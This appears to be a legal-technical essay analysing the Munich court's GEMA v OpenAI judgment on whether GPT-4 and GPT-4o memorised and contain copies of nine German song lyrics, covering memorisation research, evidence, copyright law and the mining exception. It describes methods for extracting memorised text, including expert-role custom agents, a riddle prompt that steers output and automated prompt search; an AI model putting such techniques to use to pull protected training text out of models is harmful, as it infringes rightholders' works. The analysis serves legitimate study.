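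In a 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues turned this kind of check into a method by pairing books from Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors. They took the highest probability the model gave to any passage in each new book as the limit for ordinary prediction. For the 70B model, these limits were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*.

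Much of this memorised text would never appear in an answer. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to generate, which at a thousand attempts per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The authors therefore propose to call a text extractable only if the model has memorised it and someone could realistically get the model to produce it. GEMA's lyrics count as extractable under this definition because they appeared after simple questions.

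*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) isolates the effect of training more directly by comparing Llama 3.2 models in English and Dutch before and after further training on a set of public-domain works. Exact reproduction rose from close to zero to close to complete. Further training on a small collection is much more concentrated than pre-training on the web, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about GPT-4.

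Researchers have also extracted memorised training text from commercial models, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

None of these experiments tested song lyrics separately, and most of the texts were in English. A famous lyric is short, repeats its chorus and exists in many nearly identical copies online, which should make memorisation more likely than for a novel, but this is an inference. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* mentions earlier work that found more memorisation in languages that had less training data than closely related ones. There is far less German than English text online, so there is at least no reason to expect German texts to be less likely to be memorised.

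### How much a model can hold

The research closest to OpenAI's position is *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that a model's output does not prove memorisation, because a model can add two numbers correctly even if that sum was not in its training data, and a sufficiently determined user can get a model to output almost anything.

Their alternative is to measure memorisation as the number of bits by which having the model shortens a description of a text. They first trained small GPT-2-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences of tokens. These have no grammar or meaning, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. As the researchers increased the amount of data, the total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

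The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with random labels that gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter. In both experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

These limits are too low for a model to store all of its training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, while Morris and colleagues put the training data of one such model at around 7 terabytes, some 2,000 times as much. But a large model would have room for nine songs, since a lyric might run to 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits uncompressed, which is the capacity of about 4,500 parameters.

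In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text with all duplicates removed. With small training sets, the models could complete every training passage. As the sets grew, the success rate fell until it was almost the same as for passages the models had never trained on. At that point, general language ability explained all the remaining correct completions.

OpenAI could cite this finding to support its view that models learn patterns and do not keep texts. The finding probably holds for the average web page. It is much less helpful for the nine lyrics, because the researchers had removed the repetition that comes with a popular song and because the sequences they matched were only 64 tokens long in total. Cooper and colleagues add that failing to find memorisation with one procedure does not undermine a properly calibrated finding made with another.

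### What makes memorisation more or less likely

The judges based their view of repetition on a study of models that write computer code (paragraph 170), and the book experiments are consistent with that view. Cooper and colleagues found the most memorisation in popular titles. In *Beloved*, the seven largest models, from several companies, had all memorised the same two passages, both of which contain famous lines that many websites quote. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce Bible verses and part of a Barack Obama speech. A model can therefore memorise the best-known parts of a work even if its developer left that work out of the book collection.

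A model's size also affects how much it memorises. Llama 3.1 8B memorised much less than the 70B version, although both trained on the same books. Individual works can be exceptions. Pythia 12B, though much smaller, had more highly extractable passages from *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B did. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

Models of similar size can also differ widely in how much text they memorise. With 50-token prompts, the researchers could extract about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 6% from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% from DeepSeek V1 67B. Within Meta's series, newer models generally memorised more than older ones of the same size. The Llama results therefore show that memorisation on this scale is possible, but they are a poor guide to how much OpenAI's models have memorised.

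The main way to reduce memorisation is deduplication, which means removing repeated texts from the data before training. Removing every duplicate is hard. Morris and colleagues used an already deduplicated web collection, but after cutting the texts to 64 tokens, they still had to remove 1 to 2% of the sequences because they had become identical to others. Lyrics pose a further problem because copies on different websites have different line breaks, typing errors, chords and surrounding advertisements, so a program that looks only for identical pages will keep them all.

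## The evidence from GEMA's test prompts

The Regional Court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contain the nine lyrics. It based this finding on the answers ChatGPT gave when GEMA's lawyers asked for the songs, and did not examine the parameters of either model.

### How GEMA's lawyers questioned ChatGPT

GEMA filed screenshots of one chat for each song, known in the case as Annex K 2. The lawyers' questions, translated from paragraph 27 of LG München I, were:

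- What are the lyrics of [song title]?
- Who wrote the lyrics?
- What is the chorus of [song title]?
- Please also give me the first verse.
- Please also give me the second verse.

The lawyers used several accounts. They tested GPT-4 in ChatGPT, and for GPT-4o they built custom agents, a feature that lets paying customers give the chatbot standing instructions. The instructions described each agent as an "expert in song lyrics" that knew all the lyrics artists had written and could reproduce them correctly and completely (paragraph 29).

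ChatGPT did not search the web in any of these chats, and the lawyers had switched the search function off in the agents. With search on, ChatGPT could have copied a lyric from a page it found, and the answer would not have been evidence about the model's parameters.

In further tests, the lawyers also asked for the songs' guitar chords. If ChatGPT gave only the chords, they asked for the words (paragraph 31). This implies that ChatGPT sometimes added the words without being asked. These tests produced more outputs for all nine songs.

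The judges do not report how many attempts the lawyers made, how many failed or which model produced which chat. The missing model information matters because the court's order covers all nine songs in both models, but Annex K 2 has only one chat per song. The further tests may supply the missing evidence, but the judgment does not break down their results by model.

### How close the answers came

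ChatGPT altered all nine lyrics to some extent. The judges identified passages in four of them that it reproduced word for word (paragraphs 245 to 256).

| Song | Passage ChatGPT got right | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| "Über den Wolken" | First verse and chorus, about 75 words | Invented text elsewhere |
| "Es schneit" | Chorus, 34 words, repeated three times | Different punctuation, varying spelling of one word, invented verses |
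| "36 Grad" | Chorus, 25 words | Invented first verse |
| "Männer" | First four lines, 15 words | Invented text elsewhere |

For "Atemlos", "Bochum", "Junge", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist", the judges wrote only that ChatGPT had repeated so much of the lyrics that the originals were undoubtedly recognisable (paragraph 244). They referred to a side-by-side comparison in the case file but gave no word counts.

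OpenAI wanted the court to assess each answer separately. The judges treated the two answers in the "36 Grad" chat as one output and held that the invented verse did not make the chorus less recognisable (paragraph 247). Assessing them separately or together makes little difference to the question of what the model had retained, since the chorus is exact.

### The court's inference and OpenAI's objections

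At paragraph 171, the judges explain that comparing outputs with known training data can prove memorisation, provided the prompts are simple and the text is long enough. They considered these conditions met. The prompts were very simple, the lyrics came back in clearly recognisable form, and both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data. The judges ruled out chance because of the lyrics' length and complexity (paragraph 175).

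OpenAI objected on several grounds (paragraphs 87 to 89 and 97):

- GEMA had provoked the outputs by trying its prompts several times.
- The agents' role as lyrics experts had pushed the model off its neutral course.
- GEMA's own screenshots showed that the outputs were inconsistent.
- Nearly all the outputs were hallucinations, not faithful reproductions.
- GEMA had offered no specific facts about storage in the model. By relying on the concept of memorisation, it had in effect conceded that an output does not prove a fixed copy.

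The judges answered the charge of provocation by noting that the questions were simple. They saw the further tests as evidence that ChatGPT could produce the lyrics repeatedly (paragraph 190). They also held that the original lyrics remained recognisable despite the hallucinations. The judges never addressed the agents' instructions, although OpenAI had expressly raised them.

### The 13-question riddle

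OpenAI also gave the court an example of how a user can steer a model towards a chosen text. It was a riddle of 13 small tasks, each with a one-word answer. The prompt told the model to join the answers into a sentence, in lower case and without any explanation. The tasks included:

- another word for "without breath" (*atemlos*)
- the result of 6 times 6, as a number (36)
- the word *Laufrad*, a balance bike, without *Lauf* but with a G (*Grad*, meaning "degree")
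- the surname of Manuel, Germany's goalkeeper when it won the 2014 World Cup (*Neuer*, which also means "new")
- the usual German word for an electrical device with rotor blades that moves air (*Ventilator*)

The resulting sentence mixed lines from the choruses of "Atemlos" and "36 Grad".

The judges accepted that users can provoke outputs, but thought the riddle supported GEMA's case (paragraphs 173 and 174). To get a few lines, OpenAI had needed a long series of tasks that led away from the meaning of the songs, whereas GEMA's lawyers had asked for the songs by name.

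That contrast is sound, because the riddle determines every word of the answer, so a model that had never trained on either song could solve it. Cooper and colleagues show the same problem in a method that automatically searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. The method worked on Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, for a famous quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. Success with the method is therefore not enough to show that the model memorised the Gretzky quotation.

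However, the judges went too far when they wrote that the riddle supported their finding of memorisation. The riddle shows what a provoked output looks like and that GEMA's questions were different, but it is not evidence for or against the models having memorised the lyrics.

### How strong the inference is

Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they treat it as evidence of memorisation (Cooper 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*). Of the four exact passages, only the one from "Über den Wolken" clearly meets this standard. The chorus of "Es schneit" is close and may meet it, because German words usually break into more tokens than English ones. But it repeats several phrases, which are easy to predict once they have appeared. "Männer" almost certainly falls short, and "36 Grad" may too.

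This does not mean that ChatGPT produced those passages by luck. The standard is strict because researchers consider a false claim of memorisation worse than a missed case. It is hard to think of a good explanation other than memorisation for ChatGPT producing exactly those 25 words when asked for the chorus of "36 Grad". Still, the judges' reasoning is too broad, because they relied on the length and complexity of the lyrics rather than the length of the matching passage, which is what makes a chance match unlikely.

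Recognisability, the legal test for altered texts, is also a loose measure for this purpose, because an adaptation can be recognisable without reproducing any long passage exactly. The evidence is presumably strongest for the five songs that ChatGPT reproduced in large part, but the judgment does not give the length of the matches.

GEMA's questions largely meet another of Cooper's criteria, that the prompt must not give away the answer. Cooper criticises a study that claimed to recover up to 85 to 90% of some books from fine-tuned models, one of them based on GPT-4o. Its prompts contained detailed summaries of the target passages, and it counted matches as short as five words, so a model could assemble some of them from names and phrases in the summaries. GEMA's lawyers supplied only the song titles. The titles reveal a little of the lyrics, since "Männer" begins each of the four lines and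 "Es schneit" accounts for 8 of the chorus's 34 words, but the model had to supply the rest.

The agents' instructions did not contain any lyrics either. They may have made the model more likely to answer, which matters because OpenAI says it trains its models to avoid repeating training texts (paragraph 83). They may also have made it more likely to invent a verse when it could not reproduce the real one. The expert role therefore explains the invented verses better than the exact ones. It cannot explain the GPT-4 results, because the lawyers tested that model without custom agents. OpenAI's objection is stronger as an argument about ordinary use, since most people do not tell ChatGPT that it knows every song ever written.

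If a model had a one in 10¹⁵ chance of producing a passage by ordinary prediction, a thousand attempts would raise the chance only to about one in 10¹². GEMA's lawyers therefore could not plausibly have found a long exact match this way by trying again a few times. However, filing only the successful chats could have made the models seem more consistent than they were.

### What stronger evidence would add

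The most useful addition would be a comparison with lyrics the models had never seen. An expert could use the same agents to ask the same questions about German songs released after the models were trained. If the expert role or repeated attempts were enough to produce accurate lyrics, they should also work for the new songs.

Cooper and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a statistical test. Each song gets a score, such as the probability the model gives to its lyrics. The test then calculates how unusual the score of a suspected training text would be if the model had not seen it:

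p = (1 + number of unseen songs with at least the same score) / (total number of unseen songs + 1)

If none of 99 unseen songs scored as high as "Bochum", p would be 1%. The unseen songs would have to be similar in kind to the song being tested, so a children's song such as "Es schneit" would have to be compared with other children's songs. They should also not quote older lyrics, which the model might have memorised.

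Repeated sampling would answer OpenAI's complaint about inconsistency. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) proposes measuring how many attempts a user needs before a text is likely to appear. If each answer has a probability q of containing the text, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of reproducing the lyrics, the chance of at least one reproduction is 65% after ten attempts and 95% after 29. A count of all the attempts, including the failures, would show whether GEMA's screenshots were typical.

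Token probabilities would reveal the most about the models themselves. Researchers often summarise them as perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity is 1.01 if the model gives every correct token a probability of 99%, and 2 if it gives each one 50%. It falls as the model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities. Clichés and repetitions also have low perplexity, so these figures too need to be compared with those for unseen lyrics.

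GEMA told the court that these probabilities are often close to 100% for memorised texts, and that the models contain all nine lyrics complete and unaltered (paragraphs 40 and 42). Measuring the probabilities could test both claims, for instance by showing whether GPT-4 or GPT-4o assigns a high probability to the real first verse of "36 Grad", although ChatGPT displayed an invented one.

### Who had to prove what

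In a German civil case, each side must generally prove the facts that support its position, so GEMA had to prove that the lyrics were in the models. Under section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the judges weigh all the evidence and decide whether they are convinced. They must be certain enough that no reasonable doubt remains for practical purposes, but they do not need absolute certainty.

GEMA argued that it could also rely on prima facie evidence, which allows a court to infer a fact from the typical course of events. It said that if someone puts information into a system and the system later returns the same information, one can normally assume that the system has stored it (paragraph 51). An opponent can defeat such an inference by showing a serious possibility that something else happened. OpenAI replied that experience does not support such a rule for language models (paragraph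 98).

The judges said they were convinced by the evidence as a whole (paragraph 168), so OpenAI needs more than a plausible alternative explanation on appeal. The judges did not adopt GEMA's argument, although the legal website datenrecht.ch presents it as the court's own view.

The parties also disagreed about how much OpenAI had to disclose. German courts can require a party to explain facts that only it knows if the party with the burden of proof has no access to them. This requirement, called a secondary burden of explanation, does not shift the burden of proof. If the better-informed party does not give the details that the court can reasonably expect, the court treats the other side's claim as admitted.

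GEMA pointed out that OpenAI alone controls the technical processes and that users have no direct access to the models. OpenAI said it had already explained in full how its models work. But that explanation, as the judges summarise it, is about language models in general. The judgment records no measurements by OpenAI of how likely its models are to generate the nine lyrics, although the company has the parameters and could take such measurements. The case file may contain more, since the court issued two secrecy orders.

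The judges did not need to decide whether OpenAI owed further details, because they found GEMA's chats convincing. If the Higher Regional Court finds the chats insufficient for some songs, it could expect OpenAI to provide information about those lyrics. GEMA might also use section 101a of the Copyright Act, which lets a rightholder demand to inspect something in the other side's possession if an infringement is sufficiently likely and the inspection is necessary to support the claim. The court can order measures to protect confidential information during the inspection.

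## Whether lyrics held in a model's parameters are a copy in law

A model that can reproduce a lyric does not automatically contain a copy of it in the legal sense. The Regional Court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contain copies of the nine lyrics (paragraphs 176 to 190 of LG München I). OpenAI disputes this, and legal scholars are divided.

### The definition of a copy

Neither the German Copyright Act nor the EU's 2001 directive defines exactly what a copy is. German courts use a definition from the Federal Court of Justice, under which a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly (paragraph 180). A lyric stored on a memory stick is therefore a copy, just as a printed one is, even though reading it requires a computer.

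The table shows where the parts of this test come from.

| Part of the test | German Copyright Act | 2001 directive | Cases the judges cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any technique will do | Section 16(1) | Article 2, "by any means and in any form" | *Infopaq* |
| An altered version can be a copy | Section 16(1) | Article 2, same words | *Copydan*, *TU Darmstadt*, *Vorschaubilder I* |
| A brief copy counts | Section 16(1) | Article 2, "temporary or permanent" | *FAPL/Murphy* |
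| A physical fixation must be able to make the work perceptible | Case law | No express wording | *Manhattan Bridge*, *Metall auf Metall* |
| Perception through a device is enough | Section 16(2), on sound and film recordings | No express wording | *Copydan* |

*Infopaq* (2009) concerned a Danish company that scanned newspapers and printed 11-word extracts for its customers. The Court of Justice interpreted "reproduction" broadly and held that even 11 words can be a partial copy if they express their author's own intellectual creation. In *FAPL/Murphy* (2011), it applied the reproduction right to fragments of a broadcast held briefly in a satellite decoder's memory.

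*Copydan* and *Metall auf Metall* support the Munich judges less directly. *Copydan* (2015) was about a Danish levy on memory cards for mobile phones to compensate rightholders for private copying. The judges cite it for the rule that an MP3 file is a copy, but the Court of Justice only assumed this. *Metall auf Metall* (2019) was about a two-second sample from a Kraftwerk track. The judges say the Court of Justice implicitly used the German definition in that case, but the passage they cite deals with record producers' right to control distribution, under a different directive.

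The requirement of a physical fixation is therefore much better established in German law than in EU law. Because EU law prevails, the Court of Justice could still define a copy more narrowly or more broadly than German courts do.

### How the judges applied it

The judges treated the parameters as the physical fixation (paragraph 182). Parameters are numbers in files on a server, so they are as physical as any other computer data. The judges considered it irrelevant that these numbers yield only probabilities, because Article 2 covers copies in any form and, under the directive's recitals, copyright should keep up with new ways of exploiting works (paragraph 183).

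They compared the models with MP3 files. MP3 software shrinks a recording by permanently discarding sounds that people can hardly hear, yet the resulting file is still a copy of the song. By the same reasoning, a model can hold a copy of a lyric even if some detail is lost.

OpenAI told the court that its models merely use statistical information from training to generate statistically probable sequences of tokens (paragraph 76). The judges borrowed this wording and held that the ability to do so is enough for a copy in law if the sequences recognisably reproduce the lyrics.

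The judges found the lyrics perceptible because GEMA's simple questions to ChatGPT had made them visible on a device with a screen (paragraph 189). OpenAI argued that the wording of section 16(2) sets a stricter condition, that playback must be repeatable. The judges answered that GEMA's further tests met this condition anyway, and that lawmakers introduced the provision in 1965 only to make clear that records, tapes and films are copies (paragraph 190).

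The United States had a similar dispute over player-piano rolls. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that the rolls were not copies of the music, because they were parts of a machine and were not made to be read like sheet music (Cooper and Grimmelmann, *The Files are in the Computer*, 2024). Congress brought them within copyright the following year. Both episodes favour a broad view of copying, although OpenAI could point out that a legislature had to settle the matter.

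### OpenAI's argument that there is no copy

OpenAI accepts that the lyrics, like all its training data, helped to shape the parameters. But it denies that any identifiable set of data embodies a particular lyric (paragraph 96). It argued that one could point to such data in every earlier technology, even if they were in fragments. An engineer can find and delete the pieces of a text file on a hard disk without touching the other files, but nobody can do this with "Bochum" in GPT-4, because all texts share the same parameters. OpenAI told the court that, in the current state of research, it cannot make a trained model unlearn a particular text (paragraph 84).

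Researchers who think that models can contain copies agree with much of this description. Lemley and Cooper write that even the people who build models typically do not know exactly what information a model retains or where it is stored. According to Cooper and Grimmelmann, a model has no index, and no method can list all the works it has memorised.

OpenAI also argued that a lyric comes into being only when the model processes a prompt, and that the operator does not know until then what the model will generate. A CD comes with a defined way of playing it back, but OpenAI said that training a model does not establish any procedure that would reliably retrieve a lyric.

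The law professor Alexander Peukert made similar objections in a 2026 article, which Förster summarises in his lecture slides. Peukert argues that the parameters do not represent any particular work and that the output is not settled before the model generates it. He also argues that the court artificially split a single event, a prompt leading to an output, into two copies.

The complaint about splitting is the weakest of these. Copyright law routinely distinguishes a file on a web server from the copy on a visitor's screen, even though the visitor sees only one text. Training and chatting also happen at different times, often many months apart. The absence of identifiable data is a harder problem for the court.

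### Whether a copy must be separable

The judges replied that a copy does not have to be separable from the data around it (paragraphs 184 and 185). They rejected an argument in an article by the copyright scholars Matthias Leistner and Lucie Antoine, which cites Court of Justice rulings in support of such a requirement.

The main ruling is *Levola Hengelo* (2018), in which a cheese producer claimed copyright in the taste of a spreadable cheese. The Court of Justice held that authorities must be able to identify a protected object clearly and precisely. A taste fails this test because it depends on subjective and changeable sensations. The court repeated the principle in *Cofemel* (2019), on clothing designs, and referred to it in *Brompton* (2020), on a folding bicycle.

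The Munich judges read these cases as being about whether something is a work, not whether someone has copied it. That reading is convincing because anyone can identify the lyrics of "Bochum" precisely, whatever form a copy takes.

But the judges showed only that these rulings do not require separability. They cited no ruling that it is unnecessary in a medium like this one, where the data of many works overlap. They also confused matters by adding that the fixation in the model can itself be identified with sufficient precision and objectivity. This is the *Cofemel* test for works, which they had just found irrelevant to copies, and they did not explain how anyone could identify the fixation.

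Paragraph 186 has a related gap. The judges say that the models contain the lyrics in reproducible form and that the lyrics are "thus" embodied, so they infer physical fixation from the ability to reproduce the lyrics. If that ability were always enough, the fixation requirement would be pointless, and any device that someone could get to produce a text would count as a copy of it.

When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, the economist Tyler Cowen mocked the idea that a model's parameters can contain a copy of a text. He wrote that with a precise enough way of measuring a toothpick and translating the result, one could find the newspaper's lead article in it, so the *Times* should sue the toothpick company.

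Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that the information in Cowen's example comes entirely from the person doing the measuring. They imagine a program that repeats whatever the user types. It can output any article ever written but contains none of them. A language model differs from this program when it produces text that the prompt did not supply. Its ability to reproduce a work is therefore evidence of a fixation only if the prompt does not already contain the work.

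The Munich judges had such evidence, because GEMA's lawyers supplied little more than song titles. Their conclusion can stand despite this objection, but the appeal judges should state the test more carefully.

### How far the compression comparison holds

The judges answered the point about scattered data with a comparison from an article by the lawyer Paulina Jo Pesch and the computer scientist Rainer Böhme. A progressive JPEG file first stores a rough version of the whole picture and then adds detail in several passes. The file is still a copy of the picture, even though the data for any one spot, such as a face, are spread through it.

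This shows that a copy's data can be scattered, but OpenAI had already accepted that when it said earlier technologies sometimes stored works in fragments. It objected that the data in a model do not belong to any particular work. All the data in a progressive JPEG belong to one picture, whereas a single parameter can contribute to thousands of texts.

An archive that compresses many files together would be a closer comparison. When a phrase appears in several files, the archive can store it once and refer back to it, so the files depend on shared data. Nobody doubts that the archive contains copies of the files. Sharing data with other works therefore cannot in itself rule out a copy.

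The archive has a table of contents, though, and its software restores every file. Cooper and Grimmelmann concede that this difference matters somewhat. A JPEG has a standard decoder that needs no further information from the user and produces practically the same picture each time. A model has no standard procedure for recovering a particular text, so the user has to find a suitable prompt, and the answer may vary.

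The variation in ChatGPT's output is the easier part to deal with, because it comes from decoding, the step that picks each word. A lyric held in the parameters is still there when ChatGPT picks a different word. Lemley and Cooper report that their near-complete *Harry Potter* text, a 99.2% match to the original, came out the same every time on the hardware they used.

The dependence on a prompt is harder, because a prompt can contain anything from a title to the entire text. Information theory offers a way to measure how much the model contributes. If a model gives a text the probability P after a certain prompt, a person with that model and prompt needs this much further information to pin down the exact text:

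further information in bits = −log₂ P

One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For a chorus of 50 tokens, the results are:

| Probability of each correct token | Further information needed |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.7 bits |
| 0.9 | 7.6 bits |
| 0.5 | 50 bits |

The chorus takes up about 1,600 bits as plain text. In the top row, the model and the question supply nearly all of it. In the bottom row, someone would have to answer 50 yes-or-no questions correctly, which is hardly possible without already having the lyric.

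For a strongly memorised lyric, then, the prompt works much like the title a listener types into a music library. The comparison with a file fits well in that case, but less well as the probabilities fall. Without these probabilities for the nine lyrics, it is unclear how well the comparison fits each one.

Compression is also a poor description of what happens to most training data. Lemley and Cooper quote Emad Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, who said his company had squeezed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That would make the file at least 25,000 times smaller than the images, while a typical MP3 is about ten times smaller than the original recording. No method could restore all the images from so little data.

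A model typically retains general information about a work rather than its text. When Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening sentences of *Sandman Slim*, it named the hero, whom they had not mentioned, but made up the story. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG" of the web, and Cooper and Grimmelmann add that some parts of the picture are perfectly sharp.

The MP3 comparison shows that a model can be a copy of a work despite lost data and an unfamiliar format, but not that a model is a copy of everything it was trained on. The Munich judges did not make that broader claim. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) likewise understands the ruling as accepting, in principle, a distinction between learned parameters and stored reproductions.

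### Where scholars would draw the line

Scholars who accept that a model can be a copy disagree about how easily someone must be able to recover the work. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model can be a copy of a text even if a prompt produces the text only some of the time, or if nobody yet knows how to extract it. They compare the second case with the papyrus scrolls buried by Vesuvius in AD 79, which contained their texts even before researchers could read them using computed tomography and machine learning.

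Pesch and Böhme take a similar view under German law, arguing that a copy exists even if recovering the work takes special knowledge, such as full access to a model's parameters. The Munich judges agreed at paragraph 189, while noting that Raue disagrees in a leading commentary on section 16. The judges did not need to decide the point, since simple questions had been enough to recover the nine lyrics.

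Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to set a higher bar, treating a model as a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract from it. They find this result unsatisfying as policy but think it is the most likely one under current law. They also criticise the US Copyright Office for declaring, without citing any case, that anything contained in model weights is a fixed copy.

The choice of test would probably not help OpenAI, because asking for a song by its title is about as simple as extraction gets. The choice matters for passages that a model has only a tiny probability of producing, such as one in 10²¹, which researchers can detect only by comparing the model with the original text. A model is not a copy of these passages under Lemley and Cooper's test, but it might be under paragraph 189, depending on whether "special knowledge" can include already having the text. GEMA had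 proposed that a certain probability of recovering the work should be enough (paragraph 53), but the judges set no minimum.

Andres Guadamuz, an intellectual property scholar at the University of Sussex, accepts on his blog, TechnoLlama, that the ordinary reproduction right can cover copies in a model, and he finds the ruling useful in confirming this. But he dislikes the court's talk of storage and stresses that authors have no exclusive right over memorisation as such. He would draw the line at outputs, which he sees as the only possible proof that memorisation has occurred.

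He is right that outputs are usually the only practical proof of a copy in the model. But under the German definition, a fixation is a copy if it can make the work perceptible, whether or not anyone has looked at it. Requiring an output before the model counts as containing a copy would change that definition.

Other scholars question whether this kind of copying should concern copyright at all. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright (2026)* summarizes their views and itself argues that recovering training data does not necessarily prove that a model contains a copy. Oren Bracha thinks the opposing side focuses on the physical aspect of copying, which lies outside the expression that copyright protects. Abraham Drassinower and Alain Strowel argue that a purely technical reproduction does not use the work "as a work" because it communicates nothing to anyone.

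This principle is attractive, but it fits badly with current EU law. The Court of Justice treated fragments in a satellite decoder's memory as reproductions, although viewers never look at that memory. The 2001 directive also exempts certain temporary technical copies, which would be unnecessary if technical copies did not count as reproductions. OpenAI would need to persuade the Court of Justice to change its approach.

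German scholars have kept arguing about this since the ruling. Peukert rejects the court's view, but Hofmann, writing in the same journal in 2026, finds the ruling convincing at its core, according to Förster.

American arguments that models are copies also need care in a European case. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that no particular legal result follows from the technical facts, and they suggest that courts wishing to spare AI developers should rely on fair use, a flexible American defence, rather than deny that there is a copy. European courts cannot do this, because once they find a reproduction, the user of the work needs permission or a specific exception in the legislation. The definition of a copy therefore matters more in Germany than in the United States.

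### What follows if a model is a copy

If a model is a copy of the works it has memorised, copying the model means copying those works. Lemley and Cooper explain that, under American law, downloading an open model's weights to a company's server would then be reproduction, even if nobody ever asked the model for the text. Fair use might excuse it.

The Munich court's reasoning would apply in Germany well beyond OpenAI. Under it, a company that installed Llama 3.1 70B on a server in Frankfurt would be making a copy of most of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. A website that offered the weights for download could also be making the novel available to the public. Individuals might be covered by the German exception for private copying, but it does not apply if the source is obviously unlawful, and companies cannot use it for their own copies.

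Someone who hosts a model cannot reliably find out which works it contains. Not knowing could protect a host from damages, which require at least negligence, but it would not prevent an injunction, which requires no fault under German law. Cloud companies that only store a customer's model are in a better position, because EU law generally exempts hosting services from liability for illegal content until they know about it.

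Section 98 of the Copyright Act also lets rightholders demand the destruction of unlawful copies, unless this would be disproportionate. GEMA did not ask for this, although the *New York Times* asked an American court to order the destruction of GPT models.

Förster asks whether the ruling in practice bans language models, since nobody could license every text the models use. In principle, a developer needs permission only for the works its model has memorised, but it does not know whom to ask if it cannot list those works.

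The location of the servers also matters, because German copyright law covers only acts in Germany. The judges found that the infringing copy was made during training. They recorded that some of OpenAI's servers are in Germany (paragraph 4), but did not record where OpenAI trained the models. If it trained them abroad, the copy that German law covers would be the one OpenAI made when it loaded the finished model onto a German server. OpenAI did not argue that anyone else was responsible for the copies in the models (paragraph 220).

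Förster asks what happens if a company keeps its models entirely outside Germany. On the court's reasoning, there would then be no copy in Germany until ChatGPT displayed a lyric to a user there, and GEMA would have to rely on its claims about outputs. This gives AI companies a reason to serve German customers from abroad. Moving the models to another EU country would be less certain to help, because Article 2 of the directive applies there too, and if the Court of Justice ruled that models can be copies, its ruling would bind the courts of every member state.

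## Whether the exception for text and data mining applies

If GPT-4 and GPT-4o contain copies of the nine lyrics, OpenAI needed a licence or a statutory exception. It had no licence, so it relied mainly on the exception for text and data mining. The Regional Court agreed that this exception applies to AI training in principle, but held that it does not cover copies that remain in the finished model.

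### What the exception permits

A computer usually has to copy texts before it can analyse them. Someone who wants to measure how often newspapers use a certain word will download the articles, convert them into one format and load them into memory. Copyright does not restrict the counting itself, only the copying, which the exception permits.

Section 44b of the Copyright Act, which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English translation, sets four conditions:

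- The work must be lawfully accessible.
- The copy must serve text and data mining.
- The person who made the copy must delete it once the mining no longer requires it.
- The rightholder must not have reserved the right to mine the work. For works available online, a reservation counts only if it is machine-readable.

These rules implement Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. Anyone can use the exception without paying the author. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive*, the exception applies even if the user has a commercial motive.

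Section 60d contains a separate exception for research, based on Article 3 of the directive. It is more generous, but far fewer organisations can use it.

| | General exception | Research exception |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 44b, Article 4 | Section 60d, Article 3 |
| Who may copy | Anyone | Research organisations, and institutions such as public libraries, museums and archives |
| Purpose | Any text and data mining | Text and data mining for scientific research |
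| How long they may keep copies | As long as the mining requires | As long as research requires, including checks of the results, with suitable security |
| Can rightholders opt out? | Yes | No |
| Can a contract rule out mining? | The directive does not prevent it | No |

### Why the court excluded copies in the model

The judges began with the principle that copyright does not protect the uncreative information in a text (paragraph 194 of LG München I). Copyright does cover the preparatory copies, but they serve only the later analysis. In the judges' view, lawmakers could permit these copies without payment because they do not affect the author's interest in exploiting the work (paragraph 195).

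The judges then accepted much of OpenAI's argument about the scope of the exception. It covers copies that developers make to prepare data for AI training (196 to 200). The European Commission had discussed the use of data for AI training in 2018, and German lawmakers mentioned machine learning in their reasons for section 44b. The judges thought the exception would extend to AI even if EU lawmakers had not foreseen it, because the directive is meant to encourage new technology.

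The judges also accepted that training may transfer grammar, common terms and links between meanings into the parameters, and even information about an author's word choice, range of expression and use of repetition (202). But they had found that training transferred the nine lyrics into the parameters in full, which in their view went beyond analysis (203).

The judges' main legal ground is the wording of Article 4, which covers copies made "for the purposes of text and data mining". A copy in the training data serves the analysis that follows. That analysis leaves another copy in the model, and the judges saw no further analysis that this second copy could serve (206 and 211).

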